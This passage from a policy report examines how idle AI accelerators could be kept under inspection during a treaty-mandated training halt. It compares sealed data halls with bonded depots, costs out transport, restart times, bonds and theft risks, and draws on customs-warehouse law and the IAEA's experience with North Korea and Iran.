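Moving trays takes almost the same labour as moving whole racks, so the choice depends mainly on transport and storage. Trays need about a third as many trucks, fit through ordinary doors and stack on ordinary shelving. The racks, pipework and switch trays stay in the hall, ready for the trays' return. Moving whole racks avoids disturbing the connections inside them and leaves only 1,389 items to count. Whole racks may be better for a short trip between two modern data centres, but trays look more practical for storage in a warehouse.

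Removing the trays would take about 350 inspector-days if one inspector can watch five crews. Sealing the same racks in place would take the ten inspection teams described earlier about nine days, or about 180 inspector-days if each team has two inspectors.

### Sealed trucks and two sets of inspectors

Scher and colleagues would let inspectors observe any transfer of AI chips, which would require 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval. The inspectorate could also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who has held an item and when. Inspectors would have access to transport hubs, and if a shipment crossed a border, both governments would agree on its route, custody and receipt with the inspectorate. It would be sensible to accept one notice for the whole removal, with a dated list of trucks, since 49 separate approvals would add paperwork with little benefit.

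Once installed, a truckload of 520 trays could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a day and a half. Each pallet should therefore have its own seal, and each truck should have an electronic seal that records when its doors open. The inspectorate could also set an expected arrival time for each truck. If a five-hour journey took nine hours, inspectors would check every pallet on board before the depot accepted the load.

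Keeping inspectors at both ends of the move would be expensive. The planned Swedish fuel repository has the same problem, because casks would leave one site under seal and arrive at another. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, the IAEA's rule that operators may either apply or remove a seal, but not both, would still require inspectors to be at one of the sites continuously.

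The same rule could save some effort here. Inspectors already have to be in the hall to open the rack seals and watch the packing, so they could seal the trucks there. The depot's staff would remove only the truck seals, on camera, and leave the pallet seals in place. An inspector could visit once a week to check the pallets that had arrived. At two minutes each, checking all 1,250 pallet seals would take about 42 hours. Weekly visits would save 28 inspector-days over seven weeks compared with a daily presence at the depot, which is small next to the 350 spent in the hall.

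When many small sites send hardware to one depot, it makes more sense to reverse the arrangement, with site staff attaching the seals and inspectors at the depot removing them. But no independent observer would have seen the loading, so the inspectors would have to test the trays on arrival. A hundred sites with about 250 Rubin GPUs each would send roughly 6,200 trays. At an hour per tray, ten test benches running day and night would need 26 days.

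In Sweden, nobody can check a fuel canister again once it is underground, so a mistake with a seal on the way there could leave a permanent gap in the record. A depot can reopen a pallet of accelerators, so an inspectorate could reasonably trust operators with more of the sealing than the IAEA could in Sweden, provided it tested some of the trays afterwards.

A remote depot would be harder to steal from but also harder to inspect at short notice. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

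### What the depot has to keep out

Storage temperature limits depend on whether coolant is left inside. Lenovo's *Environmental specifications* allow −40 to 70 °C for a GB300 rack filled with nitrogen, but only 5 to 70 °C if it contains deionised water. Lenovo prints the lower limit for water mixed with glycol, a type of antifreeze, as both 10 °C and 14 °F (−10 °C). One of these must be wrong, and a depot should assume 10 °C. Trays could in principle stay in an unheated warehouse only if they were fully dried.

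Lenovo's humidity limits of 20 to 80 per cent are for running equipment. For switched-off equipment, the closest guidance is for other machines. A listing by the reseller Wiredzone gives a range of 5 to 95 per cent, without condensation, for a Supermicro GPU server. Dell gives the same range for an ordinary server, with a maximum dew point (the temperature at which moisture in the air starts to condense) of 33 °C.

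Condensation is most likely on the day of arrival. If a truck has been standing at −10 °C and the depot is at 20 °C, moisture from damp air will condense on the cold metal as soon as someone opens a crate. Dell limits temperature changes to 20 °C an hour, even in storage, so the crates should warm up for at least an hour and a half, and preferably overnight, before anyone opens them. Very dry air is also a problem, because static builds up more easily.

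Dust and corrosive gases are the easiest conditions to overlook, because ordinary warehouses don't need to filter them out. Lenovo's limit for the air around its racks is that it should corrode copper and silver by less than 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre) a month. Just under that rate, two years of storage would leave a layer of corrosion about half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Lenovo also warns about zinc whiskers, tiny metal hairs that can cause short circuits. Sealed bags and filtered air would reduce these risks, and inspectors could put their seals on the outside of the bags.

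### Getting back into service

A sealed hall whose cooling loops are still full and whose cables are still connected needs the least work to return to service. The inspectors check and remove the seals, and the owner powers up and tests the hardware. NVIDIA's guide says to check first that the management network and the power shelves, which convert mains electricity for the trays, are working. Operators then start the switch trays, and finally the compute trays. A different order can cause communication problems that force operators to restart the compute trays.

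If the owner drained the loops, crews have to clean and refill them. According to Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a loop holds 200 litres of coolant, and installers spend 12 to 16 hours flushing it three times with deionised water before filling it. With 100 sets of pumps running day and night, flushing 1,389 racks would take seven to nine days. This roughly supports the seven days assumed earlier for restarting a drained site, although an owner with more pumps would finish sooner.

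Recabling takes about as long. Introl says an experienced crew of two needs 2.8 hours on average to install one rack's optical fibres if the cables arrive with their connectors fitted, and 7.5 hours if the crew has to fit the connectors on site. Fifty crews would finish in about ten working days with the ready-made cables and 26 without them. This saving in time is the main practical reason to label and keep the old cables.

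The next table compares the three cases for an owner with 50 crews working one shift. It uses Introl's shorter time for the cables and an assumed four and a half hours for a crew to unpack and refit 18 trays. The inspection, transport and testing times are guesses. NVIDIA's *Deployment Summary Validation Checklist* covers the racks, power, cooling and network but does not include times for the checks.

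| Step, in working days | Sealed hall, loops full and cables connected | Sealed hall, drained and uncabled | Trays in a depot, racks left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors check and release the hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First trucks arrive | – | – | 2 |
| Unpack and refit trays | – | – | 16 |
| Reconnect cables, flushing loops as racks become ready | – | 10 | 10 |
| Finish the last racks | – | 1 | 1 |
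| Power up and test | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **4** | **15** | **37** |

The depot total of 37 working days is about seven and a half weeks, close to the 60 days assumed earlier. With 50 crews on every shift around the clock, it would fall to about 20 days. An owner could start using the first racks well before the last ones were ready. If another tenant had taken over the hall, the wait could be much longer.

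One well-known case to check these numbers against is the Colossus supercomputer in Memphis. NVIDIA says that it and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Colossus in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor. Colossus had about 100,000 accelerators at that stage. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, xAI then added roughly 100,000 more in about 92 days.

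Nineteen days is close to the round-the-clock estimate for a depot, but the comparison is rough. NVIDIA was describing its own product and does not say how much of the machine was running when training began. Crews at Colossus were installing new servers, whereas crews bringing trays back from a depot would have to deal with worn connectors, missing labels and trays that had not run for years. But xAI had to wait for deliveries and fit out a disused factory building, while an owner returning hardware to its old hall would already have the power, the pipes and all the trays. Colossus mainly shows what a determined owner could do, since NVIDIA says that systems of this size usually take many months to years.

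### A cheat needs only a few racks

All these figures are for the whole site, and a government that wanted a quick forbidden training run would not wait for the whole site. Suppose its crews can make r racks ready each day, and it starts training once n racks are ready. A single Vera Rubin rack would need about 40 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the total time in days is:

time = n/r + 40/n

The first term grows with the number of racks and the second shrinks, and the total is shortest when n is the square root of 40r. Under the assumptions above, ten crews could refit and recable about ten racks a day. The total would then be shortest with 20 racks, which would take two days to prepare and two days to finish the run. Transport would add a day and the coolant most of another, bringing the total to just under six days.

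This is less than half of the two weeks assumed earlier for a depot whose accelerators could go to a ready hall. Twenty racks contain 360 trays, which fit on one truck. Weekly visits would therefore not be enough if the inspectorate suspected that a small hall with about 3.6 megawatts of power and liquid cooling was ready somewhere. The depot would need door alarms that report immediately, and the response would have to take much less than six days.

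The same calculation applies to a sealed hall that the owner has drained and uncabled. Ten crews that only had to reconnect cables could prepare about 29 racks a day, and the whole breakout would take about three days, not the seven days plus training time assumed earlier. Draining and uncabling still help, because a hall with full coolant loops and connected cables could, on the earlier assumption, restart in one day and reach the limit less than an hour later. A depot gives the inspectorate about twice as much time as the drained hall does, a smaller advantage than the comparison of whole sites suggests.

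### Damage and failure

Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for AI accelerators switched off for a year or more, or for trays moved to a warehouse and back. Manufacturers publish limits on the conditions that hardware should survive, but these can't be used to estimate how many trays will fail within them.

Clogs and leaks are the likely causes of failure after a move. Introl warns that a single particle can clog the narrow channels in a cold plate, and moving trays gives dirt many chances to get in. If each of the 25,000 trays has two coolant couplings, crews will disconnect and reconnect 50,000 couplings. If one in 1,000 leaked afterwards, that would be 50 leaks, and Vertiv warns that leaks can cause expensive damage to buildings and equipment. A sealed hall with full loops could also develop leaks, but most of its couplings would be left undisturbed.

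Transport exposes accelerators to shock and vibration. Dell rates its server to withstand a shock of 71 g for up to 2 milliseconds in storage, and 40 g while running. Trays full of heavy cold plates may tolerate more or less than that. A cheap shock recorder on each pallet would show which loads had been dropped and help settle disputes over who should pay for damage.

Hardware ages even when left untouched. NVIDIA's guide mentions a small lithium battery, which might be flat after some years and need replacing. Racks in a sealed hall would have the same problem as trays in a depot, so this doesn't favour either option.

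A trial would be the best way to fill this gap. An owner could move 600 trays, about 33 racks' worth, to a depot, store them for six months and bring them back. If none failed, the owner could be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for that treatment was below half a per cent. The same number of trays should stay in a sealed hall for comparison, because some would presumably fail even without being moved. Lenovo recommends keeping spares equal to at least two per cent of the trays in service, so that it can repair running systems quickly.

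### Removing only the parts that the racks need

An owner could also leave the accelerators in the hall and send away other parts the racks can't work without. The obvious candidates are the switch trays, which link the 72 accelerators in a rack, and the power shelves.

| Parts removed from 1,389 racks | Number | Crew-days | What the accelerators could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch trays | 12,501 | about 870 | Run in groups of four, which an ordinary network could join up |
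| Power shelves | 8,300 to 11,100 | up to about 460 | Nothing until someone replaced the shelves |
| All compute trays, for comparison | 25,000 | about 1,740 | Nothing in that hall |

The crew-day figures are based on assumed times of 20 minutes to remove and pack each part, plus two hours to drain a rack before crews remove its switch trays. The power shelves are air-cooled, so crews can remove them without draining the rack.

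Removing only the switch trays is a weak measure. Each compute tray in a GB300 rack has four network ports of up to 800 gigabits per second each, or 3,200 in total. Scher and colleagues treat machines as one cluster if the links between them exceed 25 gigabits per second. A cheater could therefore connect the trays with ordinary network switches and train more slowly, or run an existing model on a single tray. Inspectors would also have to remove the network switches and cables between racks.

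Taking the power shelves works better because it also stops anyone from running existing models, but all the shelves have to be taken. A GB200 rack uses about 120 kilowatts, and NVIDIA fits it with eight 33-kilowatt shelves so that it can keep running if half of them fail. Removing only half would therefore have almost no effect.

Both versions are vulnerable because power shelves can be replaced. Shelves are much easier to buy or build than accelerators, and Lenovo sells shelves from two suppliers, Delta and Liteon. If Vera Rubin racks used the same 33-kilowatt shelves, 20 racks would need only 120 shelves, which would fit in a small storeroom.

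Spare parts on site are an even more immediate problem. An owner who followed Lenovo's advice would have about 250 spare switch trays in boxes, enough for 27 racks, which could reach the treaty's limit in about a day and a half. The owner would also have about 500 spare compute trays. Inspectors therefore have to include the spares in the opening count, even if everything else stays where it is.

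The draft agreement would also need a small change. Its definition of AI hardware includes networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment, but its rule on notice and approval covers only transfers of AI chips, so an owner could bring in a truckload of power shelves without telling anyone. If the inspectorate extended the rule to these parts and counted the spares, removing the power shelves would add little work to sealing a hall. Fifty crews could take them out in about nine working days and probably put them back in less time.

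## Bonded warehouses and the risk of theft

Trays removed from a data hall need a storage site, usually run by someone other than their owner. Customs authorities have long dealt with a similar problem in bonded warehouses, where private firms hold imported goods before duty is paid and the authorities have to stop the goods from leaving untaxed.

### The American and European rules

An American importer who puts goods in a bonded warehouse pays duty only when they leave it for sale in the country, and owes none if they are exported or destroyed under customs supervision. The eCFR's *Customs Warehouses, Container Stations and Control of Merchandise Therein* divides these warehouses into classes. An accelerator depot would be closest to Class 3, a public warehouse that stores imports for many owners, or Class 1, premises that the government owns or leases for goods it has seized or is still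 examining.

A firm that wants to run a bonded warehouse applies to the director of the nearest port. It submits a blueprint and evidence of fire insurance, and keeps a manual describing its stock records. The director can investigate the applicant's finances and character, take the fingerprints of every employee, and refuse the application if the building isn't secure. The building should be impossible to break into "without such violence as to make the entry easy to detect", which is much the same standard as for a tamper-evident enclosure.

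The firm then posts a bond, a guarantee backed by an insurer or other surety. Under the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties*, this bond protects the government against any loss or expense from storing or handling the goods. The importer posts a separate bond for the duty. If customs officials ask the firm for a new bond and don't receive one within ten days, the firm can't accept more goods and must pay to have the stored goods removed.

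Staff may clean, sort and repack goods if they have a permit, but they may not use them in manufacturing. Staff record each consignment under its customs entry number, along with its location and every change in quantity. The firm must count the goods at least once a year and tell customs the date beforehand, so that officers can attend.

Only the person liable for the duty may withdraw the goods, but that person can transfer the right. Each withdrawal form shows how much was in the account, how much is leaving and how much will remain. If a carrier takes the goods onward with the duty unpaid, the firm needs the carrier's signed receipt to end its responsibility for them.

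The firm must report a theft immediately and confirm it in writing within five business days. Whoever is responsible must pay the duty and interest within 20 days after the end of the month in which the firm discovered the loss. The firm can leave small unexplained shortages for its annual report if they are below one per cent of the consignment's value and the duty on them is no more than $100.

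The U.S. Code's *Entry for warehouse* lets goods stay in a bonded warehouse for five years from the date of import, or longer if the owner gives customs a good reason. After that, under the Code's *Warehouse goods deemed abandoned after 5 years*, the government treats the goods as abandoned, sells them, and pays the owner whatever remains after duty and expenses.

The EU's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), sets no such limit on storage time, though customs authorities may set one in exceptional circumstances. This might change if the code is replaced. *Establishing the Union Customs Code and the European Union Customs Authority* (2024) is the European Parliament's first-reading resolution on a proposal to repeal it.

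### From resident officers to audits

Until 1982, the US Customs Service posted its own officers to these warehouses, mostly at the operators' expense. The officers kept records and approved the paperwork for goods coming in and out, and some held the keys. One operator complained of waiting several hours in the middle of the night for an officer to come and unlock the building.

The Customs Service explained in the Federal Register (1982) that it was withdrawing its resident officers from bonded warehouses because they took up 509 posts and cost about $10 million a year. Audits, stock checks and unannounced visits would cost about $1 million, or $650 for each of the 1,538 warehouses. Congress's auditors had already concluded in 1974 that records, bonds and periodic counts protected the government's revenue well enough without resident officers. The change took effect on 1 December 1982,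 and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms confirmed in a circular that the officers had gone.

Some operators objected that a government official on the premises deterred thieves, and one offered to pay the full cost of keeping its officer. The Service replied that the officers were unarmed, didn't patrol, and in many warehouses were present for only an hour or two a day, or even an hour or two a week. It also thought that an officer who had known the staff for years was more likely to collude with them than a team that arrived at random.

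The argument about collusion applies equally to accelerators, so an inspectorate should rotate the people it posts to a depot and occasionally send a team from elsewhere to check their work. The argument about cost is much weaker, because there would be far fewer sites. Keeping two inspectors at each of twenty depots around the clock would take about 200 people, assuming five people per post. That is less than half the number of posts the Customs Service abolished.

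The main difference is that the Service was protecting revenue. If an auditor discovers in November that a crate disappeared in March, the government can still collect the duty with interest. But if an inspectorate discovers eight months late that a truckload of trays is missing, it can't undo a training run already completed with them. Annual audits would still be useful for checking a depot's accounts, but they could not replace alarms and frequent visits.

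### What would need new law

Most idle accelerators could not legally go into a customs warehouse. American law reserves these warehouses for imported goods still subject to duty, with a few exceptions, and EU customs warehouses are mainly for goods that have not yet cleared customs. Accelerators already in use in a data hall would usually have cleared customs years earlier. Governments would need a separate law for depots, and it could copy the parts of customs law that work.

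Under a handling permit, a depot's staff could dry trays, change their packaging and replace flat batteries, as a customs warehouse may clean and repack goods. Connecting a tray to power would require an inspector, except on a test bench that inspectors control.

Another useful rule requires an operator who rents the building to promise to move the goods to another approved warehouse, or otherwise dispose of them lawfully, before the lease runs out. This matters more for accelerators because nobody would know in advance how long the halt would last.

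The five-year limit would be long enough for Buterin's halt of one or two years, but the draft treaty's halt might last decades. Extensions could solve this, but the automatic sale is dangerous. An owner who thought old chips weren't worth their storage fees could stop paying, and the government would eventually auction them. Unclaimed accelerators should go to the inspectorate for destruction instead, with compensation if the law requires it.

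Some customs rules on stock records are also too loose for a depot. A warehouse may treat identical goods from the same importer as interchangeable and assume that the oldest leave first. A depot could not use this method, because it has to track each serial number to detect a substitution.

The rule on small shortages has a similar problem. In a consignment of 25,000 trays, one per cent is 250 trays, about ten times the 24 that could reach the treaty's limit in a month. If the accelerators were free of duty, the $100 test would never apply. A depot should report every missing tray the same day.

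Closing a badly run warehouse also takes too long. Customs officials must give the operator 30 days to answer the charges. If the operator asks for a hearing, they have another 30 days to hold one, and the operator can then submit further arguments and appeal to a court. These protections are reasonable for a business that may lose its livelihood, but the inspectorate would need the power to take the keys on the first day and hold the hearing afterwards.

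### What a bond could secure

A customs bond can be fairly small because it mostly covers unpaid duty and related costs. Suppose 24 Vera Rubin trays disappear from a depot. Matching the computing capacity of one tray with H100s would cost about $500,000 at 2025 prices, so the missing trays would be worth roughly $12 million. That estimate is probably too high, since newer chips tend to cost less per unit of computing. At an illustrative duty of five per cent, the government would lose $600,000.

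A bond for a pause has three other things to cover. The first is the owner's loss. The second is the cost of finding out what else has gone. The third is the operator's temptation to sell the trays itself, which requires the largest sum. If the operator would make a profit G from a theft, and the chance of discovery is p, the bond B has to satisfy:

p × B > G

This assumes that a dishonest operator keeps the money from the sale even when caught. The bond therefore has to grow as detection gets worse. The next table shows the calculation for the example, assuming that smugglers pay twice the legal price and that each technician costs $100 an hour.

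| Purpose | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid duty, as in a customs bond | 5% of $12 million | $0.6 million |
| Compensating the owner | 24 trays at $500,000 | $12 million |
| Recounting the depot | 2,900 tests, two technicians for an hour each | $0.6 million |
| Removing the profit, 90% chance of discovery | $24 million ÷ 0.9 | $27 million |
| Removing the profit, 50% chance of discovery | $24 million ÷ 0.5 | $48 million |

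A $48 million bond would also be large enough to pay the owner and fund the recount. That is $2 million for each missing tray, or four times the legal price, and the contract could state the amount per tray to avoid later disputes over damages. If a surety charged one per cent a year, the bond would cost the operator $480,000 annually. The surety would also have a reason to send its own auditors.

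The bond would not cover a much larger theft. A truck with 520 trays would carry about $260 million of hardware, and the whole depot would hold about $12.5 billion. No single surety is likely to guarantee $12.5 billion. Operators could instead buy ordinary theft insurance for large losses, and the inspectorate could limit how much hardware any one firm held.

Bonds are also a weak deterrent to an owner who wants to use the accelerators. A company that expected a secret model to earn it billions would accept losing $48 million. For a sealed hall, the inspectorate could require the owner to post a bond against broken seals and late access. This would encourage the owner to maintain the building and answer alarms, but would not be enough to prevent a deliberate breakout.

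The bond money should also be out of the host government's reach. Customs bonds are payable to the government because it is owed the duty. In a pause, the host government may be the one cheating, which would make a bond payable to it worthless. The bond could instead be payable to an international body and backed by a surety in another country.

### Locks, guards and records

In its guidelines for warehouse operators, the US customs agency recommends fences, lighting, cameras, staffed or monitored gates, and background checks (CBP 2012). It also recommends that private cars not park beside the cargo and that management or security staff control the locks and keys. An accelerator depot could use nearly all of these measures, but the operator should not hold all the keys.

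American law still gives a customs officer and the operator joint custody of the goods. A depot could apply this literally by fitting two locks to every storeroom, one for the operator's key and one for the inspectorate's, so that neither could enter alone. The problem from before 1982 would then return, since nobody could enter to deal with a fire or burst pipe until both keyholders arrived. One solution is an emergency door that anyone can force open, setting off an alarm and breaking a seal. After any such entry, inspectors would have to check every pallet seal.

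The guards should work for a different company from the warehouse staff, and they should search vehicles on the way out. Outside working hours, they could also keep the forklift keys. A pallet of 20 packed trays weighs about 700 kilograms, so without a forklift a thief would have to break it open and carry the trays out one by one.

US customs officials can demand the names and birth details of everyone a warehouse employs to handle goods, but not of people who work for an outside contractor that loads or transports the goods. In a depot, the contractor's workers are the people most likely to be alone with a tray of accelerators, so the operator should have to list them too.

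In a depot, the inspectorate should also keep its own register of every tray, and nobody who can change either its records or the operator's should have a key to the storeroom. Since 1982, American warehouse operators have recorded arrivals and departures themselves. During a trial of that system, one operator hired somebody to do the officer's job, and the Service reported that the new employee was more efficient and cost less than half as much. But the operator pays such an employee and might order a false entry.

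Lenders also need to see the register. Owners may have borrowed against their accelerators, and a dishonest warehouse operator could issue two receipts for the same pallet, leading two banks to believe they had a claim on it. A single register, in which the inspectorate recorded the serial numbers covered by each loan, would prevent this.

### Surprise counts

The operator of a customs warehouse announces the date of the annual count. Unannounced checks are more useful for finding thefts, but they depend on how quickly officers can reach the goods. Customs once planned to require aisles in warehouses. The Federal Register (1997) records that it dropped the requirement after an operator complained that the space was precious, and instead let operators have a reasonable time to produce the goods. In a depot, that would be long enough to borrow a pallet from another building to replace a stolen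 one. Inspectors should be able to reach any pallet unaided, even though aisles would make the depot larger.

On arrival, inspectors should close the doors and choose pallets at random from their own register. They could weigh each pallet without breaking its seal. One missing tray would make a pallet about five per cent lighter, which an industrial scale would easily detect, so a thief would have to replace the tray with something equally heavy.

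Suppose an insider does this with one tray a week, each time from a different pallet, and restores the seal. Every four weeks, inspectors open some of the 1,250 pallets and test every tray in them. The table gives the chance that they have found at least one fake by the end of each period.

| Pallets opened at each visit | After 12 weeks (12 trays gone) | After 24 weeks (24 gone) | After 48 weeks (48 gone) |
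|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 64% | 98% |
| 50 | 62% | 97% | more than 99% |

Fifty pallets hold 1,000 trays, which ten test benches would need about four days of continuous work to check on each visit. Fifteen pallets would take just over a day. Checking fifty is worth the effort if 24 trays is the loss that matters, because checking only fifteen leaves about a one-in-three chance that the insider steals that many before being caught.

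These figures assume that the thefts are spread over many pallets. If the insider replaced the entire contents of two pallets with fakes, opening 50 pallets at each visit would expose the theft only about eight per cent of the time. Seals, locked doors and cameras that record every pallet leaving its place would have to provide most of the protection against that.

### Release only on a checked order

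A thief with convincing papers can steal from a bonded warehouse without breaking in. Under CBP's guidelines, staff should identify drivers and compare departing cargo with the delivery order. These checks would stop a driver who tried to take pallets that weren't on the order, but not one whose forged order matched the pallets he took.

American customs law also lets an owner sign over the right to withdraw goods from a bonded warehouse and leave the new holder's name blank, under the eCFR's *Warehouse and Rewarehouse Entries and Withdrawals*. Whoever has the form can then write in their own name, file it with a bond, and claim the goods. This is convenient for traders who resell a cargo several times, but it would be reckless in a depot holding accelerators, because stealing the form would be a first step to stealing a pallet.

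A release procedure for a depot could work as follows:

1. The inspectorate approves the transfer and sends the depot an order that lists the tray serial numbers, pallet seals, carrier, driver and destination.
2. The depot manager calls a second office of the inspectorate on a number already on file. The person who answers has a separate copy of the order and reads out some of the seal numbers.
3. The owner and the receiving site each confirm the transfer through their own contacts.
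4. After a waiting period of at least a day, an inspector checks the driver's identity and the seals, and unlocks the storeroom with the manager.
5. The receiving site reports the arrival to the inspectorate, and the depot keeps the trays on its books until then.

These checks would fit within the draft treaty's notice period for transfers. The second office matters most, because a hacker who had broken into the first office's email could send a perfect order and then answer any questions about it. Staff should also take approved trays straight out of the building. American warehouses may keep released goods if they separate or mark them, but released trays in a depot would be easy to confuse with those still under control.

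### Who would steal accelerators, and from where

Accelerators are valuable enough for their weight to attract organised thieves. If a Vera Rubin tray weighs 29 kilograms, like its predecessor, it is worth about $17,000 per kilogram. The whole rack is worth about $5,000 per kilogram and is far harder to move. Ten trays would fit in a van, would be worth $5 million together and, if properly installed, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 72 days.

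There is also an illicit market for accelerators. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to one million H100s have been smuggled, which would be worth $3 billion to $31 billion at 2025 prices. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth $2.5 billion, enough to buy at most 80,000 H100s. If most of those servers reached China, as prosecutors allege, a single buyer could account for much of the lower estimate, which suggests that the true total is well above 100,000.

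A halt would probably lower the legal price of accelerators, because few people would want to buy ones they could not switch on. The illegal price would probably rise, because smugglers' customers would have fewer other sources. Insured values based on the legal price would then understate a thief's profit. Thieves might also prefer older servers that can run in an ordinary server room.

A depot is an easier target than a sealed hall for a gang that wants a truckload. The trays are already packed, and one forklift could load 26 pallets, holding 520 trays, in about 80 minutes at three minutes a pallet. In a sealed hall, the same trays would be spread over 29 racks. At the earlier estimate of six person-hours to pull out and dry the trays from one rack, ten thieves would need about 17 hours. They would probably skip the drying, but even at three times the speed they would need almost six hours.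 Guards or police would therefore have to reach a depot within about an hour of an alarm, but would have much longer to reach a hall.

Moving accelerators to a few depots leaves fewer sites to guard. If 100 data centres each had four guard posts staffed around the clock, they would need about 2,000 guards. Three depots with ten posts each would need 150. Many data centres already have guards, so the real saving would be smaller, though owners might dismiss them once the halls stopped earning money. Thieves can also choose the worst-guarded of 100 sites. But one successful raid on a depot could take hardware from dozens of owners, and a fire could destroy everything stored there.

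Insiders are a risk in both places, but at different times. Moving 100,000 accelerators gives around 100 crew members, plus drivers and warehouse staff, a chance to handle the trays. After that, almost nobody needs to enter the storeroom. A sealed hall requires very little handling at the start, but technicians keep coming in for maintenance as long as the halt lasts.

| Thief | Sealed hall | Depot |
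|---|---|---|
| Gang that wants a truckload | Slow work, so police have hours to respond | Fast once inside; stopped only by guards and quick police |
| Employee who takes a tray at a time | Rack seals and cameras | Two locks, searches, surprise counts |
| Driver with forged papers | Nothing is due to leave, so any truck is suspicious | Second-channel check |
| Warehouse operator | No operator to steal | Separate register and bond |
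| Owner who wants to sell the hardware | Weak protection, because the owner controls the building | Strong, if the operator is independent of the owner |
| Owner who wants to use the hardware | Alarms and power meters, with little time to respond | No power or cooling, and a removal to detect first |

The clearest advantage of a bonded warehouse over a sealed hall is that it better protects the accelerators from their owner, who is the most dangerous potential thief because only the owner already has a hall in which to run them all. A sealed hall gives better protection against ordinary criminals, who usually have no such hall but could still run an existing model on a stolen tray.

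None of these controls would stop a host government that wanted the hardware for itself, because it could order the guards to open the doors.

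## When a government breaks the seals or expels the inspectors

A host government that wants idle hardware back can cut the inspectors' seals in front of them, as North Korea did at its Yongbyon nuclear site in December 2002.

### North Korea

Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stopped work at the main plants of its Yongbyon nuclear complex. For the eight years the arrangement lasted, IAEA inspectors stayed in the country and confirmed that a small reactor, its fuel factory and a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used fuel, remained idle.

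According to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), the government announced on 12 December 2002 that it was lifting the freeze, and asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras. The IAEA proposed technical talks the same day. On 21 December it learned that North Korean staff had cut most of the seals at the reactor. Over the next three days they did the same at the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. On 27 December the government told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

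The inspectors detected the breach immediately because they were there, watching officials cover the cameras and point them at the wall. The IAEA later reported that about a hundred North Koreans looked on as the equipment came down, and that the inspectors took home the cut seals and the recordings from all 15 cameras. The agency therefore had a good record up to the breach but no means of preventing it.

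On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's Board deplored the removals "in the strongest terms", in a resolution that CBS News (2003) reproduced. By 27 February the press was reporting that the reactor was running again. The IAEA had seen signs of this in satellite images but could not confirm it without inspectors, according to UN News' *IAEA deplores alleged restart of nuclear facility in DPR of Korea* (2003). In August 2006 the IAEA still could not draw any conclusions about the country's nuclear activities, according to its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2007).

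A data hall would have given the Board far less time. Suppose a government had opened a sealed hall of 100,000 H100-equivalents on 21 December and had it running a day later. By 24 December, when the last seals at Yongbyon came off, the hall could have done about 17 times the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and by the Board meeting nearly 130 times. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that extracting plutonium from the stored rods would take weeks, and North Korea itself expected to need one to two months to restart the reactor.

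A gap like the nine days between the first letter and the first cut seal would be useful in an AI halt, though a government planning a secret run would presumably not send a letter. The IAEA spent those days on correspondence because it had nothing else prepared. An inspectorate could agree in advance what follows a notice of withdrawal, but the host government can overrule the people who would carry out most of the obvious measures, such as cutting the power to the hall. A lock inside the chips, controlled by outsiders, would be an exception if someone had installed it beforehand.

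North Korea also argued that the freeze came from its deal with the United States, so the IAEA had no say in ending it. The agency answered that a separate safeguards agreement still required seals and cameras on the nuclear material. An agreement to idle accelerators should say which controls survive if a government leaves the halt. That would settle the legal question, though the safeguards agreement did not stop North Korea from removing the seals at Yongbyon.

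The site shut down again on 15 July 2007, and the IAEA finished sealing it on 10 August. Slides from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describe the sealed plants as "readily reversible". The governments negotiating with North Korea therefore also wanted some of the equipment taken apart, a step they called disablement. According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2008), the working definition was making a restart "more difficult, but not impossible". North Korean workers, under American technical supervision, took out the wooden interior of the reactor's cooling tower and cut two of the four steam lines into the reprocessing plant. They had completed 10 of the 12 agreed steps by 14 February 2008.

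Siegfried Hecker, a Stanford professor who had just visited the site, estimated that North Korea would need six to 18 months to resume making about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year (Kim 2008, *N. Korea Could Restart Nuclear Reactor Operation*). Five years earlier, when the reactor was only sealed, its government had expected to need at most two months. If both estimates were right, disablement made a restart take at least three times as long.

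Its weak point was that the removed parts were stored at Yongbyon. According to a September post on Arms Control Wonk (2008), North Korea offered to store them anywhere in the country, but the United States chose Yongbyon because the equipment was too contaminated to put at a second site. That month, North Korea apparently broke the seals on some or all of the equipment and began moving parts while American and IAEA staff were still there. It also asked the IAEA to unseal the reprocessing plant, which the agency finished doing on 24 September (IAEA, 2008). Arms Control Today's *North Korea Moves to Restart Key Nuclear Plant* reported that North Korea said it would introduce nuclear material there within a week. Seals remained on the used fuel rods (PBS, 2008).

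In October the government barred inspectors from all the facilities at Yongbyon (Scoop's *DP Korea*). It let them back within days, after the United States removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. It expelled them in April 2009.

Accelerators are not radioactive, so an inspectorate would not have to keep their power shelves or connectors beside the hall. Storing these parts in another country would at least make the host find replacements. A second idea from 2007, ending maintenance, suits accelerators less well. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reported that at least one negotiating party wanted North Korea to stop maintaining the plants, given how quickly it had restarted them in 2003. Owners of accelerators expect them to work after the halt, so neglecting them would defeat one purpose of custody.

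### Iran

Iran gave more notice before removing the IAEA's seals. In August 2005 it took them off a uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, and in January 2006 it removed those at its Natanz enrichment site while IAEA inspectors were present. By April it had announced that it was enriching uranium.

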